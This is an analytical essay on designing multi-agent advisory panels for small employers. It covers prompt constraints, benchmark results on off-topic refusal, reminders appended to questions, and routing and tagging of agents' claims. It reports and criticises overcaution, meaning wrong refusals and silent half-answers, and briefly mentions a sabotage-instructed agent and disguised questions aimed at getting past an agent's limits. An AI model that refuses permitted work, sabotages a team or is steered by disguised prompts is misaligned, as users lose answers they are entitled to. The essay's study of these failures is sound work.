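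Ju and colleagues are more optimistic. In their programming teams, they replaced two of three identical coders with coders built on other models. After the change, teams that had used only Llama or only InternLM wrote more working programs. Ju and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in knowledge, but in both cases one of the new coders ran on Qwen, by far the best of the three models. Qwen teams had a success rate of 71%, compared with 31% for Llama and 5% for InternLM. Better evidence for their explanation is that the Qwen team did only modestly worse after weaker coders replaced two of its members.

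They also planted a false belief in one coder, for instance that the Python function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct" when it is "set". The Qwen teams' success rate stayed within half a percentage point of 71.5%, and the teams often found another way to write the program. But a program also fails visibly when it calls a function that doesn't exist, while an agent can state the wrong rule on holiday pay without any comparable failure.

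Averaging can also protect a group from a bad member. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's result hardly suffered. They suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise dilutes a saboteur's contribution as well as an expert's. Similarly, if the employment-law agent made a serious mistake about the designer's holiday, an outsider's objection might be the only warning the coordinator received.

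A developer who wants such warnings can get better ones from a second employment-law agent. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, compared with the 42% that looked disputed in the panel with three outsiders. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. To keep their errors as independent as possible, the developer should build the second agent on a different model. When the two disagree, the coordinator can't tell which is right, so the firm has good reason to ask a human lawyer.

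## Prompt constraints and the cost of over-restriction

The simplest way to stop the tax agent from discussing holiday pay is a prompt constraint, an instruction in the prompt about what an agent may and may not answer. A developer can write one in minutes and try it without training anything. However, the agent may also refuse questions it should answer.

### A constraint for the tax agent

A full constraint has five parts: a role sentence, a list of allowed subjects, a list of forbidden subjects, a text for referring questions elsewhere, and examples. For the tax agent in the panel of two, it could read:

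> You are the tax adviser on a panel for small employers in Great Britain. An employment-law adviser on the panel receives every question you receive. Answer questions about income tax, National Insurance and other deductions from pay, including whether a person is employed or self-employed for tax. Do not say what rights a person has at work, such as holiday, notice or protection from dismissal. You may still ask about facts that affect both tax and those rights. Decline unrelated subjects, but in an emergency tell the user to call the emergency services. If a question covers both tax and rights at work, answer the tax part in full, then name the part you have left out and add: "Our employment-law adviser will answer this. Tax status does not settle it." For example, if a firm asks whether its courier is self-employed and how much notice to give him, explain how to work out his status for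 tax and refer the question about notice.

The role sentence mentions the other adviser so that the tax agent can leave holiday pay to that adviser. The allowed list covers questions that an overcautious agent might refuse, such as one about student-loan deductions. The permission to ask about shared facts lets the agent find out whether the designer can send a substitute, which it needs to answer the tax question.

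Without a forbidden list, a model may reasonably go beyond its role. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes an example from the rules for Anthropic's Claude models, in which Claude can typically help with a general coding question even if the developer's prompt focuses on customer service for one software product. Vague prompts also cause trouble for programs that screen out off-topic questions, because these programs have to compare each question with the prompt. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) lists extremely open-ended system prompts among the limitations of such programs.

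Lists of allowed and forbidden topics can overlap. HRHelper, one of the OffTopicEval assistants, may explain deductions on a payslip but may not give tax advice. If an employee asks why tax took so much of her pay this month, her question arguably belongs on both lists.

Examples can also conflict with the rules they are supposed to illustrate. EnrollBot, which helps students apply to university, must refuse anything outside its scope with one exact sentence. But in one of the prompt's examples, it declines a visa question in different words and sends the student to the immigration website or the university's international office. That reply is more useful to the student than the required sentence, but it gives the model two conflicting patterns to follow.

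### Adding the prompt one part at a time

Lei and colleagues divided the OffTopicEval prompts into eight parts and added them cumulatively, testing five open-weight models with each version. The order below follows the eight headed parts of their printed prompts. The table shows results averaged over the five models.

| Last part added | In-domain questions accepted | Plain out-of-domain questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
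|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | 88% | 53% | 2% |
| Main tasks | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Allowed behaviour | 87% | 60% | 6% |
| Forbidden behaviour | 88% | 65% | 10% |
| Defence against manipulation | 86% | 83% | 27% |
| Exact refusal sentence | 82% | 89% | 34% |
| Examples | 81% | 90% | 31% |
| Summary | 81% | 86% | 30% |

The rules against manipulation produced the largest gain, even on plain exam questions, which contain no manipulation. Those rules also require the assistant to stay strictly within its subjects and discard off-topic requests. The forbidden list includes unrelated content, but its examples are politics and hacking, and a model may not infer that astronomy is forbidden too. If so, a developer should state the general limit as well as name particular subjects.

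The examples and the summary hardly helped on average, and they seem to have harmed some models. Llama-3.3 70B refused 84.64% of plain questions with six parts but only 70.69% with all eight. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 74.64%, but its table has 84.64%.)

With longer prompts, Mistral 24B's acceptance rate for in-domain questions fell from 90.57% to 71.73%, although Lei and colleagues conclude that prompt length has little effect on acceptance. Their conclusion is roughly true of Llama, whose rate fell by about three percentage points. With only the opening description and main tasks in its prompt, Mistral already refused 97.36% of undisguised out-of-domain questions and accepted 85.81% of in-domain ones. The other six parts of the prompt mainly helped it refuse disguised questions, but they lowered in-domain acceptance by 14 points. A developer whose clients don't disguise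 their questions would probably do better with the short prompt.

The researchers always added the parts in the same order, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributes by itself. The refusal sentence might have less effect without the defence rules above it. With all eight parts, Qwen-3 30B accepted 71.24% of in-domain questions in this experiment but 84.57% in the main test, though the prompt should have been the same. Differences of a few points in the table therefore may not be meaningful.

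### Two reminders after the question

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to the end of the user's message, where it is the last thing the model processes before replying. They suspected that a cleverly worded question weakens the effect of the system prompt.

One reminder, P-ground, tells the model to "forget about the above text and focus on system prompt", then decide whether to respond. The other, Q-ground, has the model write the closest minimal version of the user's question before it decides. For example, the model might reduce a leave-request form with four planets in a dropdown menu to "Which planet is the largest?", which is clearly outside HRHelper's domain.

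| Model | Accepted, no reminder | Accepted, P-ground | Accepted, Q-ground | Reworded refused, no reminder | Reworded refused, P-ground | Reworded refused, Q-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 98.29 | 91.43 | 4.21 | 85.43 | 37.09 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 | 86.19 | 88.57 | 23.95 | 96.80 | 73.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 79.65 | 76.26 | 76.44 | 99.27 | 89.36 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 | 84.38 | 90.76 | 27.75 | 80.03 | 75.10 |
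| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.19 | 98.40 | 63.35 | 73.36 | 74.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 56.57 | 81.93 | 37.32 | 93.81 | 70.56 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 | 37.14 | 92.66 | 18.21 | 69.30 | 19.46 |

In English, both reminders made every model refuse more of the reworded questions, but their effect on legitimate, in-domain questions varied widely. With P-ground, Llama's acceptance rate for these questions barely changed, while Flash-Lite's fell by 40 percentage points and Gemma's by 37. Qwen and Mistral accepted more of them than before. The overall improvements for GPT-5 and Flash-Lite are listed under Q-ground in the paper's table but attributed to P-ground in its text, so a developer who relied on the text would choose the worse reminder for Flash-Lite.

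A good result in English may not hold in other languages. With P-ground, Mistral's acceptance fell from 75.43% to 30.48% in Chinese and from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi, while Llama's stayed above 91% in both languages.

It is uncertain why the reminders work. Both also require the model to start its decision with "Yes" or "No", which alone might make it consider whether to answer at all, but Lei and colleagues didn't test this forced choice without the rest of the reminder. The wording of P-ground could also explain some of the lost acceptance, because the "above text" includes the user's question, and a model that followed the instruction literally would have nothing left to answer.

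### What a reminder does to 1,000 questions

Whether a reminder is worth using depends on how many questions of each kind an agent receives. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 are in-domain and 50 are out-of-domain, with 25 of those plain and 25 reworded. If the agent behaves as it did in the test, then:

Outside answers stopped = 25 × (rise in plain refusal rate + rise in reworded refusal rate)

Extra legitimate questions refused = 950 × fall in acceptance rate

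For Flash-Lite with P-ground, this gives:

Outside answers stopped = 25 × (0.0114 + 0.5649) ≈ 14

Extra legitimate questions refused = 950 × 0.4010 ≈ 381

For Llama with P-ground:

Outside answers stopped = 25 × (0.2867 + 0.8122) ≈ 27

Extra legitimate questions refused = 950 × 0.0133 ≈ 13

The next table compares several such counts with the change in the operational safety score. A minus sign in the second column means the agent answered more questions outside its domain, and a minus sign in the third means it refused fewer legitimate questions.

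| Model and reminder | Outside answers stopped | Extra legitimate questions refused | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, P-ground | 27 | 13 | +41 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, Q-ground | 15 | 78 | +23 |
| Qwen-3 30B, P-ground | 23 | −15 | +27 |
| Phi-4 15B, Q-ground | 15 | 42 | +18 |
| GPT-5, Q-ground | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Q-ground | 9 | 140 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, P-ground | 14 | 381 | −8 |
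| Gemma-3 27B, Q-ground | −7 | −180 | −6 |

Q-ground improves Flash-Lite's score even though the model's errors of both kinds rise from about 48 to 179 per 1,000 questions. Gemma's score gets worse, although it refuses 180 fewer legitimate questions and gives only seven more answers outside its domain.

The score does not reflect this because it combines two rates without accounting for how many questions each applies to. Q-ground raises Flash-Lite's average refusal rate from 68% to 85% and lowers its acceptance rate from 97% to 82%. The gain is slightly larger than the loss, and because the score is a harmonic mean, it gives more weight to changes in the lower rate, which was the refusal rate. But in this example the loss applies to 19 times as many questions as the gain.

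A developer who knows the share of out-of-domain questions can work out when a reminder reduces the total number of errors. If that share is q, the reminder helps when:

q × (rise in average refusal rate) > (1 − q) × (fall in acceptance rate)

With P-ground, Llama passes this test once out-of-domain questions make up about 2.4% of the total. Flash-Lite would pass only if the share reached 58%, which would mean that most users were asking the wrong agent.

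The assumption that half of the outside questions are disguised favours the reminders. If all 50 were plain, P-ground would stop less than one outside answer from Flash-Lite and still cause 381 extra refusals. With Llama, it would stop about 14 outside answers and still cause 13 extra refusals.

These counts treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. P-ground is worth using with Flash-Lite only if an outside answer is more than 26 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With Llama, it is worth using even if an outside answer is only half as bad.

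### Over-restriction on straddling questions

Over-restriction covers omissions as well as refusals. Sometimes an agent misapplies a sensible limit. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, an agent over-refuses if it turns down a legitimate, safe request without a valid reason, such as a policy or approval requirement that warrants the refusal. But the policy itself may be at fault. If the developer forbids the tax agent to discuss "employment", the agent obeys its policy when it declines to explain how to tax an employee, and the firm doesn't get an answer that the agent was built to give.

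The most obvious form of over-restriction is refusing a straddling question entirely. The tax agent declines because holiday pay is outside its remit, leaving the firm's tax question unanswered. P-ground and Q-ground may encourage this, because they make the agent choose between "Yes" and "No" when the right response is to answer one part and refer the other.

A wrong refusal also becomes more likely when a full answer needs several agents. If two agents each accept their own part with probability a, independently of each other, the firm gets both parts with probability a². At OffTopicEval's acceptance rates, two agents built on Flash-Lite would give a complete answer 93% of the time without a reminder and 32% of the time with P-ground. Two Llama agents with P-ground would do so 97% of the time.

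An agent can also answer the part of a request that falls within its domain and leave out the rest without saying so, as OffTopicEval's rule for mixed requests calls for. This does no harm when the omitted part is a request for hacking tips. But if the firm asks whether its designer is self-employed and whether it owes her holiday, and the tax agent replies only that she is self-employed, the firm may well take that as the answer to both questions.

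This omission is easy to miss in a test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies ways of not complying with a request. An explicit refusal contains words that decline the request, an implicit refusal leaves the reader to infer it, and partial compliance delivers a recognisable part of the task. A half-answer would count as partial compliance whether it silently omits the rest or openly refers the reader elsewhere for it, so a tester also needs to check whether the reply names what it has left out.

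User ratings may not reveal the omission either. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States different replies to requests that might be harmful. Some replies seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague or incomplete. These lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave an explanation or offered related information fell in between.

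If clients react similarly to half-answers about tax and holiday, a developer who follows their ratings may favour silence over an honest referral. This is a guess, because the participants rated single replies to questions on topics such as privacy and offensive language, and none of them had to act on the replies. A firm that learned a year later that it owed holiday pay would presumably lower its rating.

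The rules for Claude forbid this kind of omission. According to the passage thezvi quotes, Claude need not explain why it declines all or part of a task, but it should be open about not helping.

The last form of over-restriction leaves a gap that no agent covers. Suppose the firm asks how much its bookkeeper will actually receive in her final payment. The employment-law agent is allowed to work out only her notice, and the tax agent only the tax. If each declines because it can't complete the calculation alone, the firm gets no answer, even though the two agents could produce one together. The tax agent could instead calculate the payment for one, two and three months' notice, and the coordinator could pick the figure that matches the notice the employment-law agent found.

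Careless definitions of the agents' domains can also create gaps. If the tax agent must avoid questions about rights and the employment-law agent may advise only on "employees", neither can decide whether the designer is a worker. Testing each agent separately won't reveal the gap, because each refusal is correct under that agent's own constraint. A developer can find such gaps by dividing a sample of questions that span domains into parts, naming the agent responsible for each part, and checking for parts that have no agent.

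### Three replies to the firm

The tax agent could refuse the designer question, answer the tax part and refer the rest, or answer the tax part and add an opinion on holiday, warning that holiday is outside its field. How useful each reply is depends on whether another agent also answers.

| Tax agent's reply | If the employment-law agent also answers | If the tax agent answers alone |
|---|---|---|
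| Refuses the whole question | The firm learns about holiday but not tax | The firm learns nothing |
| Answers on tax and refers the holiday question | The firm learns about both | The firm learns about tax and knows what it still has to ask |
| Answers on tax and adds a flagged opinion on holiday | The firm learns about both, but the answers may conflict | The firm learns about tax and has an opinion on holiday that may be wrong |

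In the full panel, the partial answer with a referral is clearly best. The flagged opinion gives the coordinator a second view from an agent that wasn't asked for one.

The choice is harder when the tax agent works alone. Suppose the designer earns £500 a week, so 5.6 weeks of paid holiday would cost the firm £2,800 a year. The agent's opinion is that she is owed nothing, and such opinions are wrong 30% of the time. If the firm relies on the opinion, its expected liability is 0.3 × £2,800, or £840 a year. A referral to an outside lawyer who charges £200 would be cheaper on average. Relying on the opinion would be cheaper only if such opinions were wrong less than about 7% of the time (£200 / £2,800).

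These figures are invented and assume that the firm ignores the warning. A firm that reads the opinion and still consults the lawyer loses nothing. But if the opinion is harmless only when the firm heeds the warning, giving both amounts to a referral with the added risk that the firm won't consult the lawyer.

Developers need a scoring rule that recognises a good partial answer. *Workerville* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents at work, uses criteria close to this. An agent that leaves part of a task undone can still pass if its refusal is justified and it reports the refusal honestly and completes the remaining safe work. The tax agent's referral meets all three conditions, while a blanket refusal and a silent half-answer each fail one. Similarly, for restricted content, some worked examples in OpenAI's Model Spec treat a flat refusal as a violation if the model could have helped with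 the permitted part.

The same reply could count as a refusal under the instructions for a judging model in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which class partial help as a refusal if it withholds the core of the request. If the firm mainly wants to know about holiday, a judge applying that rule to the tax agent alone would record a refusal. To avoid this, the developer should score each agent on its own part and the panel on the whole question. Counting only refusals and answers would be no better, because it would miss partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026) identifies nine models that refused fewer than half of a set of sensitive biology questions but gave partial help with at least 10% of them.

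### Is a wrong refusal the safer error?

A cautious developer might accept many wrong refusals, reasoning that they are always safer than wrong answers. A firm that gets no answer is no worse off than before it asked and can ask someone else, whereas acting on a wrong answer could leave it owing a year's holiday pay.

This assumes that the firm notices the refusal, can find another adviser and has time to wait. The firm can miss a refusal when the agent answers only part of a question without saying so, and it may have nobody else to ask if no other agent on the panel covers the subject. It may also have a deadline. If the firm asks on the due date how to pay over its payroll tax, and the agent declines because the question mentions salaries, the firm may pay late and owe interest.

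Refusals can also lead people to worse advice. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that links frustration with a system's behaviour to people abandoning the system. A firm that gives up on the panel may take the whole question to a general-purpose chatbot, which is not restricted from answering both halves.

If the expert in the earlier panel of four wrongly declines a question in its own domain and one outsider answers, the coordinator has only the outsider's answer, which has a 70% chance of being right instead of 90%. Constraining the employment-law agent too tightly therefore makes it more dangerous for the tax agent to answer outside its domain.

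Some developers and researchers hold that refusing has drawbacks. Anthropic states in its guidance for Claude that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", though it accepts that not helping is sometimes justified despite the drawbacks. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear safe way to complete the task. This rule affected only 233 of 9,308 runs, or 2.5%. A broader class, in which agents did no harm but abandoned the task or refused it unnecessarily, made up 12.5% of runs.

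The argument for refusing is strongest when a wrong answer could do severe or irreversible harm and the user can quickly reach someone qualified. If a client asks the tax agent which dose of a painkiller is safe, many wrong refusals may be acceptable if they prevent one dangerous answer. Questions about holiday pay seldom meet these conditions.

Whether to use P-ground can depend on the model. In the invented costs for the designer, a wrong refusal costs a client £200, the price of asking an outside adviser, and an outside answer costs £840 on average. With Flash-Lite, P-ground causes about 26 extra refusals for each outside answer it stops, so it would cost clients more than £5,000 for each £840 saved. With Llama, it would cost them about £92 for the same saving.

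## Domain tags on questions and on claims

A domain tag assigns a question, part of a question or a claim to a domain, such as "tax" or "employment rights". Prompt constraints leave each agent to judge where its own subject ends, but tags let a developer move much of that judgement to other parts of the system. A router can tag the firm's question to decide which agents answer it. A coordinator can tag the claims in the replies to decide whose answer counts and which answers it may compare.

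### A label for "none of these"

Chatbot developers tagged questions before they had large language models. A banking assistant, for example, would match each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as activating a card or reporting a lost one. If the list had no label for other subjects, the assistant would label a question about the weather as whichever banking request it most resembled. One remedy was to add a label meaning "none of these". Researchers call the task of recognising questions that match no listed intent out-of-scope or out-of-domain intent detection.

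*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He et al., 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could recognise unsupported messages from a prompt that listed the supported intents and asked for one of them or "unknown". With five intents on the list, it recognised 73% of the unsupported messages. With 40, it recognised only 32% and gave most of the others a supported label. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task recognised 91% with the short list and 77% with the long one. One example message per intent raised ChatGPT's results to 89% and 46%, but with five examples per intent, the long-list result fell back to 33%.

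Closely related intents were harder to tell apart. In another test, ChatGPT recognised 58% of unsupported messages when the intents came from ten different domains, but 39% when they all concerned banking, even though the banking list was about half as long. That version of ChatGPT is old, and current models may do much better. A panel of experts has the advantage of a short list of labels, but those labels are often closely related, as tax and employment law are.

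### One agent or several

In single-label routing, each question gets one tag and goes to one agent. AG2's router works this way, storing its choice in a variable that holds one domain at a time. If it tags the designer question as finance, only the finance specialist replies. The specialist's prompt includes an instruction to focus on the financial side of a mixed question "while acknowledging the broader context". A specialist that follows this instruction stays within its domain, but no agent answers the question about holiday.

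Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent ran into a similar problem in technical support. A customer's slow website may be due to the network, the application or the service that stores copies of its pages around the world, and a different agent handles each. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TCAndon-Router*, therefore use multi-label routing, in which the router can choose a set of agents. Their router reads a description of every agent, writes out its reasons and then names the set. A further agent merges the replies. During training, the router earns a reward for choosing well:

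R = α × |P ∩ C| / |P| + (1 − α) × |P ∩ C| / |C| − β × max(|P| − |C|, 0)

P is the set of agents the router picked and C is the correct set. The first fraction is the share of picked agents that are in C, and the second is the share of agents in C that the router picked. The last term penalises picking too many agents, and α and β are weights the developer chooses.

For the designer question, the correct set is the tax agent and the employment-law agent. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β, a router that picks only the tax agent scores 0.75, and one that picks both correct agents and a medical agent scores 0.73. Training would therefore slightly favor leaving out the employment-law agent over adding the medical agent, although only the first mistake leaves the firm with its question about holiday unanswered. A panel's developer would probably want a smaller β.

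Bala and Shah (2026), in *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems*, measured how often routers pick exactly the right set of agents for a message. They used 3,000 real chatbot messages and 12 agents for tasks such as fetching data, forecasting and drawing charts. Since 40% of the messages needed two or three agents, a router that picks only one agent could be exactly right on at most 60%. A small model trained on 2,400 of the messages picked the exact set 73% of the time, while GPT-4o, working only from descriptions of the agents, did so 19% of the time.

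The gap probably exaggerates GPT-4o's weakness. Automatic rules produced the "correct" sets, so the trained model could learn the rules' patterns from examples while GPT-4o had to guess them. Bala and Shah note that GPT-4o often chose a plausible set that differed from the official one. The trained model's result is still useful, because a developer also has private conventions about which agent handles what, and a general model needs examples to follow them.

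The trained model tended to leave agents out. It included every required agent for 74% of the messages and added an unnecessary one only about three times per 100 messages. With different settings, it included every required agent for 92% but added about 24 unnecessary agents per 100 messages. Bala and Shah attribute the better coverage to a penalty on expensive agents, but those settings also lowered the score threshold for selecting an agent from 0.60 to between 0.52 and 0.56. The lower threshold seems the likelier reason, since a penalty alone can only exclude agents.

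Asking every agent ensures that no relevant one is left out, but it can make answers slower and less accurate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Talk to Right Specialists*, gave each agent its own collection of documents and compared asking all of them with using an ideal router that always chose the right ones. On short factual questions, a system built on the model Qwen-Plus was right 83% of the time with the ideal router and 68% when it asked every agent, and the average time rose from 13 to 73 seconds. Asking every agent was also less accurate than using the same model without any documents, which was right 75% of the time.

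### Splitting the question

Choosing the right two agents does not stop either from answering outside its domain. In Zhao and colleagues' system, every chosen agent receives the same question, so the tax agent would still read "do we owe her paid holiday?" and might answer it.

A router can avoid this by splitting the question and tagging each part. The tax agent would receive "Is our freelance designer, who works mostly for us, self-employed for tax?" and the employment-law agent "Do we owe paid holiday to our freelance designer, who works mostly for us?" Each part has to repeat the facts that both agents need. A careless split would send the employment-law agent "Do we owe her paid holiday?" without identifying her. Splitting also requires extra model calls. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and comparing routers, includes two routers that split questions, and both need additional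 calls to divide the question and combine the answers.

Some parts of a question depend on others. If the firm asks what its dismissed bookkeeper will receive, the tax agent needs the length of her notice period before it can answer. Wu and colleagues handle such questions in rounds. Their server sends the question to the most relevant agents, checks which parts their replies have answered, rewrites the question to cover only what remains, and chooses agents again.

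Dong, Lin and colleagues, in *S-DAG*, arrange the agents in advance instead. Their system gives each subject in a question a weight. For a question about how much more light a telescope gathers than the eye, the weights were 0.4 for mathematics, 0.35 for physics, 0.2 for biology and 0.05 for engineering, and the system dropped engineering. Each remaining subject then gets its own agent, a model with expertise in that subject. Agents for lower-weighted subjects pass their answers to agents for higher-weighted ones.

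The researchers tested this on exam questions that involved about four subjects each, using 14 specialised models. The system averaged 59.7% correct, compared with 56.0% and 54.6% for two methods that sent each question to one model. A single general model, several times larger than any of the specialists, scored 60.1%. The system's score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers rated the specialists using 200 questions from the test set. The exam questions were also multiple-choice, with one answer that all the agents worked towards, whereas the firm wants separate answers on tax and holiday.

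### How much the right expert matters

A routing mistake does more harm when the agents really differ. Dong and colleagues also assigned models to subjects at random, and accuracy fell from 59.7% to 42.2%.

Matching the panel to the subject mattered much less in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where one small model played every expert. It raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in both law and mathematics. The researchers conclude that matching helps most in health and law, which require applying knowledge to a particular situation, but they rely on relative improvements, such as 8.3% in law and 2.1% in mathematics. The relative improvement is larger in law only because the panels answered so few law questions correctly.

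Xu and colleagues also compared panels of narrow subject experts with teams divided into a solver, a critic and a coordinator. The subject experts did better by 1.25% on average, again in relative terms. Because these gains are so small, tagging questions in a panel whose agents differ only in their prompts is mainly useful for ensuring that each part of a question gets exactly one answer.

### How tagging errors add up

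Suppose a router assigns each part of a question correctly 95% of the time, a question has three parts, and the errors are independent. Then:

Chance that at least one part goes to the wrong agent = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

About 14% of three-part questions would have at least one part misassigned. The figure is about 10% for two-part questions, such as the designer question, and about 19% for four-part ones. To keep it at 5% for three-part questions, the router would need to assign each part correctly 98.3% of the time. If errors tend to occur together, fewer questions are affected, but those have more misassigned parts on average.

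Whether 95% is realistic depends on how the questions are worded. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a router that chooses among fine-tuned versions of one model. On 60 questions written with clear clues to their subject, the router chose correctly 98.3% of the time. It also did well on existing test sets whose questions contain telling words, such as "redact" in requests to remove personal details. But it chose the matching specialist for only 23% of plain-language questions that required a database query, and for 1% of a set with no clues to the domain. In the designer question, "holiday" is a good clue, but "self-employed" points to both agents.

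If the router sends the holiday question to the tax agent, a tightly constrained agent will decline it and leave a gap. A looser one will answer outside its domain because of the router's mistake. *RealRoute* (2026), which routes questions to collections of documents, guards against such mistakes by favouring the router's preferred source while leaving limited room for others. A panel could similarly send part of a question to two agents when it is unclear which should answer, but it would then need a way to reconcile their answers.

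### Tagging the claims

A coordinator could do this by tagging what the agents say. The procedure below is a proposal, not a tested system:

1. Split each answer into claims that each state one thing.
2. Label each claim with its domain and its purpose, meaning the decision it bears on.
3. Compare two claims only if both labels match.
4. If matching claims conflict, give priority to the agent whose remit covers them.
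5. Keep claims from outside an agent's remit as flagged notes, which the coordinator can consult but does not pass on as expert answers.

The split has to preserve conditions. "She is self-employed for tax if she can send a substitute" must not become "She is self-employed for tax." *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of how claims spread among agents, uses a language model to split text this way, keeping conditions, times, negations and expressions of doubt when they affect the meaning. It also keeps attributions, so a report that officials said something does not become a claim that it is true.

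The purpose label separates claims within one domain. A worker has fewer employment rights than an employee, so "She has the right" could be true of paid holiday and false of something else, though both claims belong to the same domain. Facts that several agents need, such as the terms of the designer's contract, get their own label, and no agent has priority over them.

Suppose the tax agent replies: "She can send a substitute, so she is self-employed and you don't owe her paid holiday." The employment-law agent replies: "She isn't self-employed. She has to do the work herself, so she is a worker and you owe her 5.6 weeks' paid holiday a year." The coordinator would divide and label the replies like this:

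| Claim | Agent | Domain | Purpose | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can send a substitute | Tax | Shared fact | Terms of the contract | Compare |
| She is self-employed | Tax | Tax | Deductions from pay | Accept for now |
| No holiday is due | Tax | Employment rights | Holiday pay | Keep as a flagged note |
| She has to do the work herself | Employment law | Shared fact | Terms of the contract | Compare |
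| She is a worker, not self-employed | Employment law | Employment rights | Status at work | Accept for now |
| 5.6 weeks' holiday is due | Employment law | Employment rights | Holiday pay | Accept for now, with priority |

Without labels, the coordinator would record three conflicts, over self-employment, holiday and substitutes. The labels remove the first conflict because they show that one claim is about tax and the other about rights at work. The two claims about holiday are on the same subject, but the employment-law agent has priority there. The third conflict, over whether the designer can send a substitute, is a real disagreement.

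Both agents based their conclusions on whether the designer may send someone else to do her work, so the coordinator should settle this with the firm before answering. It could say, "Our advice on tax and holiday depends on whether your designer may send a substitute. What does her contract say, and has she ever sent one?" This is more useful than warning the firm that the experts disagree about whether she is self-employed.

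Tagging errors can also hide real conflicts, because two claims with different labels are never compared. If the coordinator labels each claim correctly 95% of the time, it labels both claims in a pair correctly about 90% of the time (0.95²), so it could miss up to one in ten real conflicts. A developer can reduce the number of missed conflicts by using few, broad purposes, though this causes some false alarms.

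### A tested relative

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest tested system, called MAGG. It decides which facts from a set of documents may enter a shared store that agents later consult, but it doesn't compare experts' answers. Each fact links two things, for example a method and the task it is used for, and the system assigns it to one or more domains. An expert agent responsible for the domain then approves, revises or rejects the fact, or passes it on for a later decision.

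The researchers ran four versions of the system on 100 scientific documents and compared the stored facts with a list made by human annotators. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of stored facts that are on the list with the share of listed facts that the system found.

| How facts entered the store | Facts stored | F1 | Share of the list found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,881 | 0.106 | 27.1% |
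| Check against the source text | 2,912 | 0.107 | 27.7% |
| One reviewer for all domains | 1,599 | 0.143 | 23.4% |
| An expert agent for each domain | 1,077 | 0.156 | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having any reviewer at all. Dividing the review among domain experts added another 0.013. In a separate measurement, the experts used more than ten times as much text per fact as the single reviewer. The experts made the store cleaner but also smaller. It held about 139 facts that matched the list, compared with about 190 without review. All the scores are low, partly because the list is incomplete and a fact had to match it exactly.

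In a test of 100 questions that each required combining two facts, answers from the reviewed store were exactly right 51% of the time, compared with 38% for an unreviewed one. This supports assigning facts to domains, but with so few questions the margin of error is about as large as the difference. All the experiments used GPT-5, and none involved an agent that answered outside its domain, so the main argument for tagging experts' claims is still the reasoning in the designer example.

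### Where claim tags can fail

Some claims belong to two domains. "She works under the firm's control", for example, is relevant to both tax status and rights at work. MAGG allows a fact to have several owners, and a coordinator can allow the same for claims. If both owners are qualified and disagree, the disagreement is real and neither should have priority. But the developer has to use joint labels sparingly. If "holiday pay" carried both labels because tax status is one of the signs of a person's status at work, the false alarm over holiday pay would return.

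Splitting can also separate claims that make sense only together. *T-FIX* (2025), which checks whether models explain their answers as experts would, at first judged each claim alone. It began grouping claims after its expert advisers objected that claims depend on one another. A coordinator should likewise keep a conclusion linked to its reasons. Otherwise it might accept "She is self-employed" even though that claim depends on a disputed fact about substitutes.

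An agent that labels its own claims may count too many of them as within its domain. The tax agent could tag "You don't owe her holiday" as a tax claim because it inferred it from her tax status. Self-labelling can still prompt an agent to stop and think. *Echoing* found less confusion of identities when agents stated their role in a separate field of each reply, and *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) has experts judge whether a question is within their domain before they respond. But such judgements can be wrong, as when ChatGPT tends to label unsupported messages as supported. It is safer to have a separate model label the claims without seeing which agent made them. The developer can then check a sample of the labels against the written remits.

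The priority rule may overrule an outside agent that is right. In MAGG, human reviewers checked 40 facts that appeared only in the unreviewed store and found at least partial support for 25. Some of these may never have reached the domain experts, but the result suggests that strict owners can reject many sound facts.

In the invented panel of four from earlier, this danger is small on average, since even the best rule for overruling the expert hardly improved accuracy. The flagged notes are more promising as a way to decide when to ask for a second opinion. If the coordinator asked for one whenever at least one outsider contradicted the expert, it would ask on 42% of questions and re-examine 73% of the expert's errors. If it required at least two outsiders to contradict the expert, it would ask on about 8% of questions and re-examine 28% of the errors.

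An outsider's reason for objecting should count for more than the number of objectors, especially if they are all copies of one model. Similarly, one of the prompts in the study by Pappu and colleagues allows the team to depart from the expert only if another agent independently gives similar, detailed reasoning for the alternative. In the designer's case, the tax agent's note might point to a clause in her contract that the employment-law agent overlooked. The coordinator could then send the clause and the holiday question to a second employment-law agent, without the earlier answers, so that the new agent doesn't simply defer to one of them.

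Finally, some questions fit no label. The firm might ask who owns the copyright in the logo its designer drew, which falls under neither tax nor employment law. A router without a "none of these" label will send the question to one of the two agents anyway. *AgentGate* (2026), a router for services such as booking flights and ordering food, can call one agent, plan for several, answer directly or escalate the request. A panel for small employers could have the same options. For the copyright question, it should tell the firm that none of its advisers covers the subject and suggest where to ask. If copyright questions keep getting the "none of these" label, the developer has good evidence that the panel needs another agent.

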